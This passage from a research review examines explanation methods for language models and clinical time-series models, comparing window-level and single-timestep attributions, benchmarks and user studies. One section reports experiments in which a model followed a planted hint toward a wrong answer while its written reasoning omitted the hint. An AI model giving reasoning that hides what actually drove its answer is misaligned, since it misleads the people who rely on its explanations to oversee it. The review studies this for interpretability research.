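Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, score sentences first and then split selected ones into phrases or words. Suppose a document has 30 sentences of 20 words each. Scoring every word means scoring 600 units. Scoring the sentences first takes 30 units, and splitting the top three leaves 27 sentences and 60 words to score, for a total of 117 units. At ten model runs per unit, that is 1,170 runs instead of 6,000. As with Dynamic WindowSHAP, the method may never split a sentence if the effects of its important words cancel out.

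### How large the unit should be

Sentences have natural boundaries, so deciding where to cut text is easier than deciding where to cut heart-rate data, but the best span size still depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared sentences with words on 20 conversations. Sentences worked better for two methods based on attention, while words worked better for AttnTrace, which scores random subsets of the text, though they required far more model runs.

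*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its tokens, so a long sentence with one decisive number can score low. The same can happen to a long time window with one decisive reading. *TokenShapley* (2025) argues for scoring individual tokens because a sentence can contain several facts.

A sentence can also be too small a unit to delete. Deleting "The patient was given insulin" makes a following sentence such as "It lowered her glucose" unclear, so part of the deletion's effect may come from the confusion. Deleting the whole paragraph avoids this. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that citations were worst when models cited single sentences and best when they cited paragraphs. But the models wrote these citations themselves, and a passage that supports an answer didn't necessarily cause it.

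### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Unlike hospital readings, which come from outside the model, written reasoning can look like the model's own account of how it reached an answer, but it may leave out a cause. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model finish.

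The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was kept. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any sentence. Scoring single sentences would find little in such cases, even though the whole stretch had a large effect. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often across all the responses, so part of its influence was in what the model left out.

The wording of a step may not show that it matters. Du and colleagues describe a geometry solution in which two steps both consider whether there has been an error. One had no effect, and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models did poorly at picking out the influential steps from the text, and even after special training they reached only 10% to 20% of the achievable score on correct responses.

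In another test, Du and colleagues asked a model for moral judgments. Without a hint, 58% of its responses had at least one influential step, but with a hint in the prompt, only 15% did. The hint had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began, so an explanation has to include scores for the sentences in the prompt as well as the reasoning.

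## Whether people understand windows better than single timesteps

Sood and Craven describe windows as less fragmented and potentially easier to interpret than isolated timesteps, and Nayebi and colleagues call them "more comprehensible for end-users". Neither paper tested this on people. There are four arguments for the claim: windows give people less to read, match how experts talk about events, keep together credit that would otherwise be spread over similar neighboring timesteps, and can include information about order. All four are plausible, but some support grouping in general more than they support windows.

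### Fewer items to read

Clinicians seem to want short explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians, and 30 preferred to see only the few most important features and their scores. But explanations don't need windows to be short, since the ones in this survey scored single timesteps and showed only five to seven features per patient.

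The usual measure of brevity is the number of contiguous windows. Sood and Craven argue that this number represents interpretability better than the accuracy of a retrained network does. TIME did far better by this measure than single-timestep permutation on the hospital network, but so did windows chosen at random. A method that allows one window per feature always gets a low count, however inaccurate its windows are. A window covering all 48 hours also counts as one, although it gives no information about timing.

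A fairer comparison would shorten both kinds of explanation in the same way. If a timestep method marks hours 31, 32, 34, 35 and 36 as important, those hours form two windows, and filling one-hour gaps merges them into one. This halves the number of windows without revealing anything new about the model.

Short explanations may also help only some readers. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), people tried to predict a model's output from explanations that were faithful and had few nonzero scores. Only the top performers did as well as expected. Some participants ignored the explanations and tried to work out the model for themselves.

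### Agreement with the way experts divide a record

Doctors already summarize measurements over stretches of time. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021) cites SAPS-II and APACHE, two widely used scores of how ill a patient is, which use the average or worst value of a measurement over a period. A finding about heart rate in the last 12 hours is therefore in a form doctors already use. Menadjiev and colleagues make a similar argument for using the named waves of a heartbeat, because two readings of equal height can belong to different waves and mean different things.

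*INSHAPE* (2026), a method that explains a classification by short segments of the series, adds an argument based on the Gestalt principle of connectedness, by which people naturally see connected elements as one group. This is a good reason to expect people to notice a window as a unit, but they could still misunderstand what the model does with it.

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measured how well groups of inputs agree with experts' own criteria. Their score is

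$$\text{FIXScore}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{|\hat G[i]|}\sum_{g\in\hat G[i]}\text{ExpertAlign}(g),$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\hat G[i]$ is the set of proposed groups that contain input $i$. An input in no group scores zero. If experts have marked their own groups, ExpertAlign is the size of the overlap with the best-matching expert group, divided by the number of inputs in either group.

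Suppose doctors divide a 48-hour record into the first 36 hours and the last 12. Twelve-hour windows score 0.50, because the last window matches the second period exactly and each of the other three covers a third of the first. Eight-hour windows score 0.30, and single hours score 0.04.

The benchmark's one time-series task uses simulated observations of supernovae and other objects whose brightness changes. A group scores well if the brightness at some wavelength follows a straight line and the record has few gaps. The task has no hand-marked groups to compare against.

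| Groups | Agreement with the experts' criterion |
|---|---|
| The whole record as one group | 0.015 |
| Random groups | 0.036 |
| Equal slices of size 5 | 0.034 |
| Equal slices of size 10 | 0.056 |
| Equal slices of size 15 | 0.055 |
| Clusters of similar segments | 0.262 |

Equal slices did little better than random groups. The clusters did much better, but clustering can merge segments that are far apart in time, so a cluster may not be a single window. Jin and colleagues didn't include single timesteps in this task.

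Jin and colleagues compared single words with longer units of text. On a politeness task, single words scored 0.685, phrases 0.635 and sentences 0.611, and they conclude that words agree best with expert knowledge. But their formula guarantees this order. A group's score is the average similarity of its words to one category, such as gratitude or apology, using whichever category fits best. Suppose "thanks" has a similarity of 0.9 to gratitude and 0.5 to apology, and "sorry" has the reverse. Each word scores 0.9 alone, but the two score 0.7 as a group because they have to share a category. Splitting a group into single words can never lower this score.

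No grouping can therefore outscore single inputs on the politeness task, but single inputs almost always score lower when experts have marked larger groups. The benchmark is useful for comparing ways of grouping, but it can't show whether grouping is better than using single inputs. The score also doesn't depend on the model being explained, so a grouping can agree with experts and have little to do with what the model uses. *T-FIX* (2025) extends the idea of expert agreement to explanations written in words.

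### Credit scattered among neighbors

Nayebi and colleagues point out that when many inputs depend on one another, their joint contribution is split into many small Shapley values, which are hard to display usefully. Suppose one pH result fills 12 hours of a record and adds 0.24 to the predicted risk. Each hour gets 0.02, so a reader looking for the largest value would instead pick a single blood pressure reading that got 0.05.

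For Shapley values, adding up the 12 scores before showing them would fix this, so the problem is partly how they are displayed. Adding up permutation scores wouldn't fix it, because swapping identical copies one at a time misses most of their joint effect, so the window has to be part of the calculation.

A deeper difficulty arises when inputs have an effect only in combination. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, analyze models that compute a prediction as a sum of contributions, each from one group of inputs. They insert a subset $S$ of the inputs into an empty record and compare the true change in the output with the change that the scores predict:

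$$\text{InsErr}(S)=\Big|f(x_S)-f(0)-\sum_{G_i\subseteq S}\alpha_i\Big|.$$

Here $f$ is the function to be explained, $x_S$ is the input with everything outside $S$ set to zero, and $\alpha_i$ is the score of group $G_i$. A group's score counts only if the whole group is in $S$. The total error is the sum of the errors over all subsets.

In this example, three hourly readings are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a function outputs $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$. The table gives the lowest total error any choice of scores can reach.

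| Groups | A best choice of scores | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Three single hours | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Hours 1–2, and hour 3 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| Hours 1–3 as one window | 2 | 2 |
| Hours 1–2 and hours 2–3, overlapping | 1, 1 | 0 |

If each hour is scored separately, a score of 1 for hour 2 is wrong when only hour 2 is present, because the true output is 0, and when all three hours are present, because the true output is 2. You et al. prove that scores for single features must have some error on functions of this kind, and that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups for zero error.

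But the groups have to match the terms, which overlap in this example. Dividing the hours into windows that don't overlap leaves as much error as scoring each hour separately. The theorem is therefore a good argument for grouping inputs that act together, but not for any particular set of windows. Inputs that act together may also belong to different features or to distant hours.

You et al. also calculate that the unavoidable total error for single features grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of subsets grows exponentially too. In the 30-feature version of their two-term function, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of 2,048 when all inputs are 1, or an average of two millionths across about a billion subsets. An explanation that scores everything at zero is useless, so this total is a poor guide to how much a reader would learn.

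In practice, models also did not reach zero error. You et al. built a model that learns its own groups and tested it on images and text. On ImageNet-S, an image data set, it misclassified 26.7% of images, compared with 9.7% for the original network. It still did better than the other models of its type.

### Showing the order itself

A score for one reading can't show that heart rate rose. TIME's order test has an advantage here because it can show whether the order of values within a window affects the model's output, but it can't show whether the model is responding to a rise, a fall, or the value at one hour.

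Showing the pattern is more informative. A shapelet is a short stretch of values whose presence helps separate one class from another. To check for one, a program slides it along the record and finds the closest match. Suppose the shapelet is 80, 90, 110 and a patient's heart rates are 78, 80, 92, 109 and 108. The closest match is 80, 92, 109, at a distance of $\sqrt{0^2+2^2+1^2}$, or about 2.2. That is below a cutoff of 5, so the record counts as containing the pattern. The same three values in reverse order would not match. A shapelet can match at any hour, so it suits fevers that start at different times in different patients.

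LASTS builds rules from such patterns to explain one prediction of any classifier. Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, describe how it works:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and reconstructs it, generates new series similar to the one in question.
2. The classifier labels them. Those with the same label serve as examples, and those with a different label show what would have changed the prediction.
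3. A decision tree learns to imitate these labels from the presence or absence of short patterns.
4. The tree's path for the original series becomes a rule.

For a hospital patient, a rule might predict high risk if heart rate contains a particular rise and blood pressure doesn't contain a particular recovery. A map of important hours can't show the blood pressure condition, because it concerns a recovery that never happened. LASTS displays such a map and the generated examples next to the rule, so the user sees timesteps, patterns and whole series.

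A clear rule can still be wrong about the classifier, because it describes the tree, which only imitates the classifier on series similar to the original. The rule also leaves out when a pattern occurs. If the classifier responds to a rise only in the last 12 hours, a rule that accepts a rise at any time is incomplete, and a window would add the missing timing. Patterns aren't always readable either. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) notes concerns about shapelets that an algorithm learns by optimization instead of copying from real series.

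### What would count as understanding

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output, say how a change to the input would affect that output, spot the model's mistakes, or make better decisions with it. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested three of them on a system that recommends items to groups of people. People were most accurate at detecting errors, partly because those questions had only two options. Questions about changed inputs were hard. Without an explanation, people took about 113 seconds to answer each one, compared with 52 seconds for predicting the output. Explanations in text or graphs changed these times very little.

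Prediction tests can also work with time series. In *INSIGHTS* (2026), science and engineering students saw six examples of a model's stock forecasts and then had to pick that model's forecast from three options. *XForecast* (2024) had people draw forecasts before and after reading an explanation in words. Explanations rated useful by an automatic test improved the drawings by 5%, while those rated not useful made them 11% worse.

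Such studies are still uncommon. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of explanations that show how a series would have to change to alter a prediction, reports that most research has concentrated on algorithms. Some researchers now also use language models, as in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025), which used them to help judge whether drawing a series as a few straight lines makes a classifier easier to interpret. Using language models is much cheaper than recruiting people, but it doesn't provide direct evidence of what people understand.

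### Two hundred people and one highlighted window

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment so far in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people curves of 200 timesteps, each with one highlighted stretch. A simulated AI sorted the curves into two classes by whether a 30-timestep stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random ups and downs of similar size filled the curves, so people needed the highlight to find the right place. They still had to work out the class from the shape under the highlight.

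Each person made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Baer and colleagues shifted the highlight to one side to vary how much of it covered the true stretch.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

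Many people scored close to chance even when the window was perfectly placed. With full overlap, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. When asked what the AI used, 23 people across all conditions described only the highlighting, not the curve.

Shifting the window by nine timesteps, 30% of its length, reduced the average advantage over guessing from 19 points to about four. The result for a 15% shift was inconclusive. For a 12-hour window in a hospital record, a 30% shift would be less than four hours. A shift might matter less in a real patient's record, since doctors know what to look for and neighboring hours are often alike. But a search can easily misplace a window by this much, so the accuracy of windows may matter more to readers than their neatness.

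Everyone in the experiment saw a single continuous highlight, so the results can't show whether they would have done better or worse with scattered timesteps or with no explanation.

### What clinicians said about timestep scores

Brown and colleagues, whose team includes Mark Craven, one of the two authors of TIME, studied explanations of an LSTM that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The network used 55 features. Each clinician saw five realistic high-risk cases with three kinds of explanation:

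- **Attributions** from Integrated Gradients scored each feature at each timestep.
- **Counterfactuals** replaced the whole course of three to five features with another patient's values, so that the predicted risk fell below a threshold.
- **Rules** listed conditions such as a heart rate above 92 at a given hour.

The table gives average agreement with statements about each kind, on a scale from −2 to 2.

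| Statement | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Attributions were rated higher on all three, and the differences were statistically significant. Clinicians evidently find scores for single timesteps readable, at least when the display leaves out most features. The counterfactuals showed whole curves, but they also answer a different question, so their lower ratings are only weak evidence about windows.

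These are mostly opinions, but Brown and colleagues also measured how much clinicians changed their rankings of the five most important features after each explanation. Attributions caused the most changes, 0.81 on average, though these changes didn't necessarily improve the rankings. All five cases were meant to look high-risk to a clinician, so the study couldn't test whether an explanation helps anyone catch a false alarm.

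No study seems to have compared how well people understand window and single-timestep explanations of the same model, so the claim that windows are clearer remains a reasonable guess.

### What a tidy window can hide

Explaining by windows loses detail that a reader may need. Suppose a patient received a drug at hour 31, and the explanation marks blood pressure from hour 25 to hour 36 as important. A doctor can't tell whether the important drop came before or after the drug, and so whether the drug might have caused it. Scores for single hours could show which came first. A window's total score can also hide two strong effects in opposite directions.

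A window drawn in one color also suggests that every hour in it matters equally, which the method may not have tested. In Nayebi and colleagues' MIMIC-III example, Dynamic WindowSHAP gave a patient's heart rate two scores, one for each part of the stay, while KernelSHAP gave positive and negative scores to scattered hours. Nayebi and colleagues find the two-window explanation more rational because heart rate was higher in the later part of the stay, when the patient's risk should be higher too. But they explain that the method stopped at two windows because neither score was large enough to trigger another split. The explanation therefore looks smooth partly because of the stopping rule. An explanation that matches medical expectations also may not be faithful to the model, and a doctor looking for a fault in the model needs to see where the model departs from those expectations.

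Someone also has to choose the window length and other settings, and Spinnato and colleagues call the choice of segmentation "completely arbitrary". The length affects a window's meaning as well as its score, since a two-hour fall in blood pressure can be part of a 24-hour rise. For this reason, *ShapeTalk* (2026), a tool for finding shapes in time series from a description such as "rise then fall", has the user choose the window length. Scoring single timesteps involves fewer such choices, but the scores still depend on the baseline input and the method.

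Changing the settings can produce two different explanations of the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study in Australian critical care, examined how clinicians respond when explanation methods disagree, which it describes as previously unstudied from the clinical side. A hospital that shows its doctors only one explanation avoids confusing them, but it also hides the disagreement, which is a useful warning.

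People may trust an explanation more because it is tidy, which is a problem if it can also be wrong. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or lowered it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people shown a perfectly placed highlight agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With only 55% overlap, accuracy was barely above guessing, but 37% still agreed. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlight was fully correct, and then only weakly.

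### Windows that open into hours

Many of these objections apply to displays that show only windows. A display could start with a few windows and let the reader open each one to see the scores of its hours, the original readings and the result with other boundaries. The reader could then resolve the drug example with one click. The reader would also see opposite effects within a window, provided the program calculates each hour's score separately instead of dividing the window's total.

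Explaining the same model at different levels can reveal different things. In a case study of *GARLIC* (2026), a model for intensive care data, total importance varied by only 5% to 10% between measurements, so no measurement stood out. Importance over time within each measurement showed that the model was strongly sensitive to particular patterns, which a summary by measurement would have missed.

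Extra levels give people more to read, which weakens the argument from brevity unless the details stay hidden until someone asks for them. In Brown and colleagues' survey, most clinicians wanted short explanations, but 18 of 39 wanted to see several kinds of explanation together.

An experiment based on Baer and colleagues' design could settle much of this. One group would see windows, another would see the same number of highlighted readings chosen singly, and a third would see windows that expand into individual hours. Some of the models should respond to one brief reading and others to an average or a trend, because each format will probably do best on the models that suit it. Each group would need about 94 people, rather than the original 50, to detect the difference of 8.6 percentage points that Baer and colleagues planned for. They had assumed a standard deviation of 0.173, but it was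 0.237 among people with fully correct highlights. At least one model should also have a fault, such as relying on whether staff measured pH instead of on the result, so that researchers can see which format helps people notice it.
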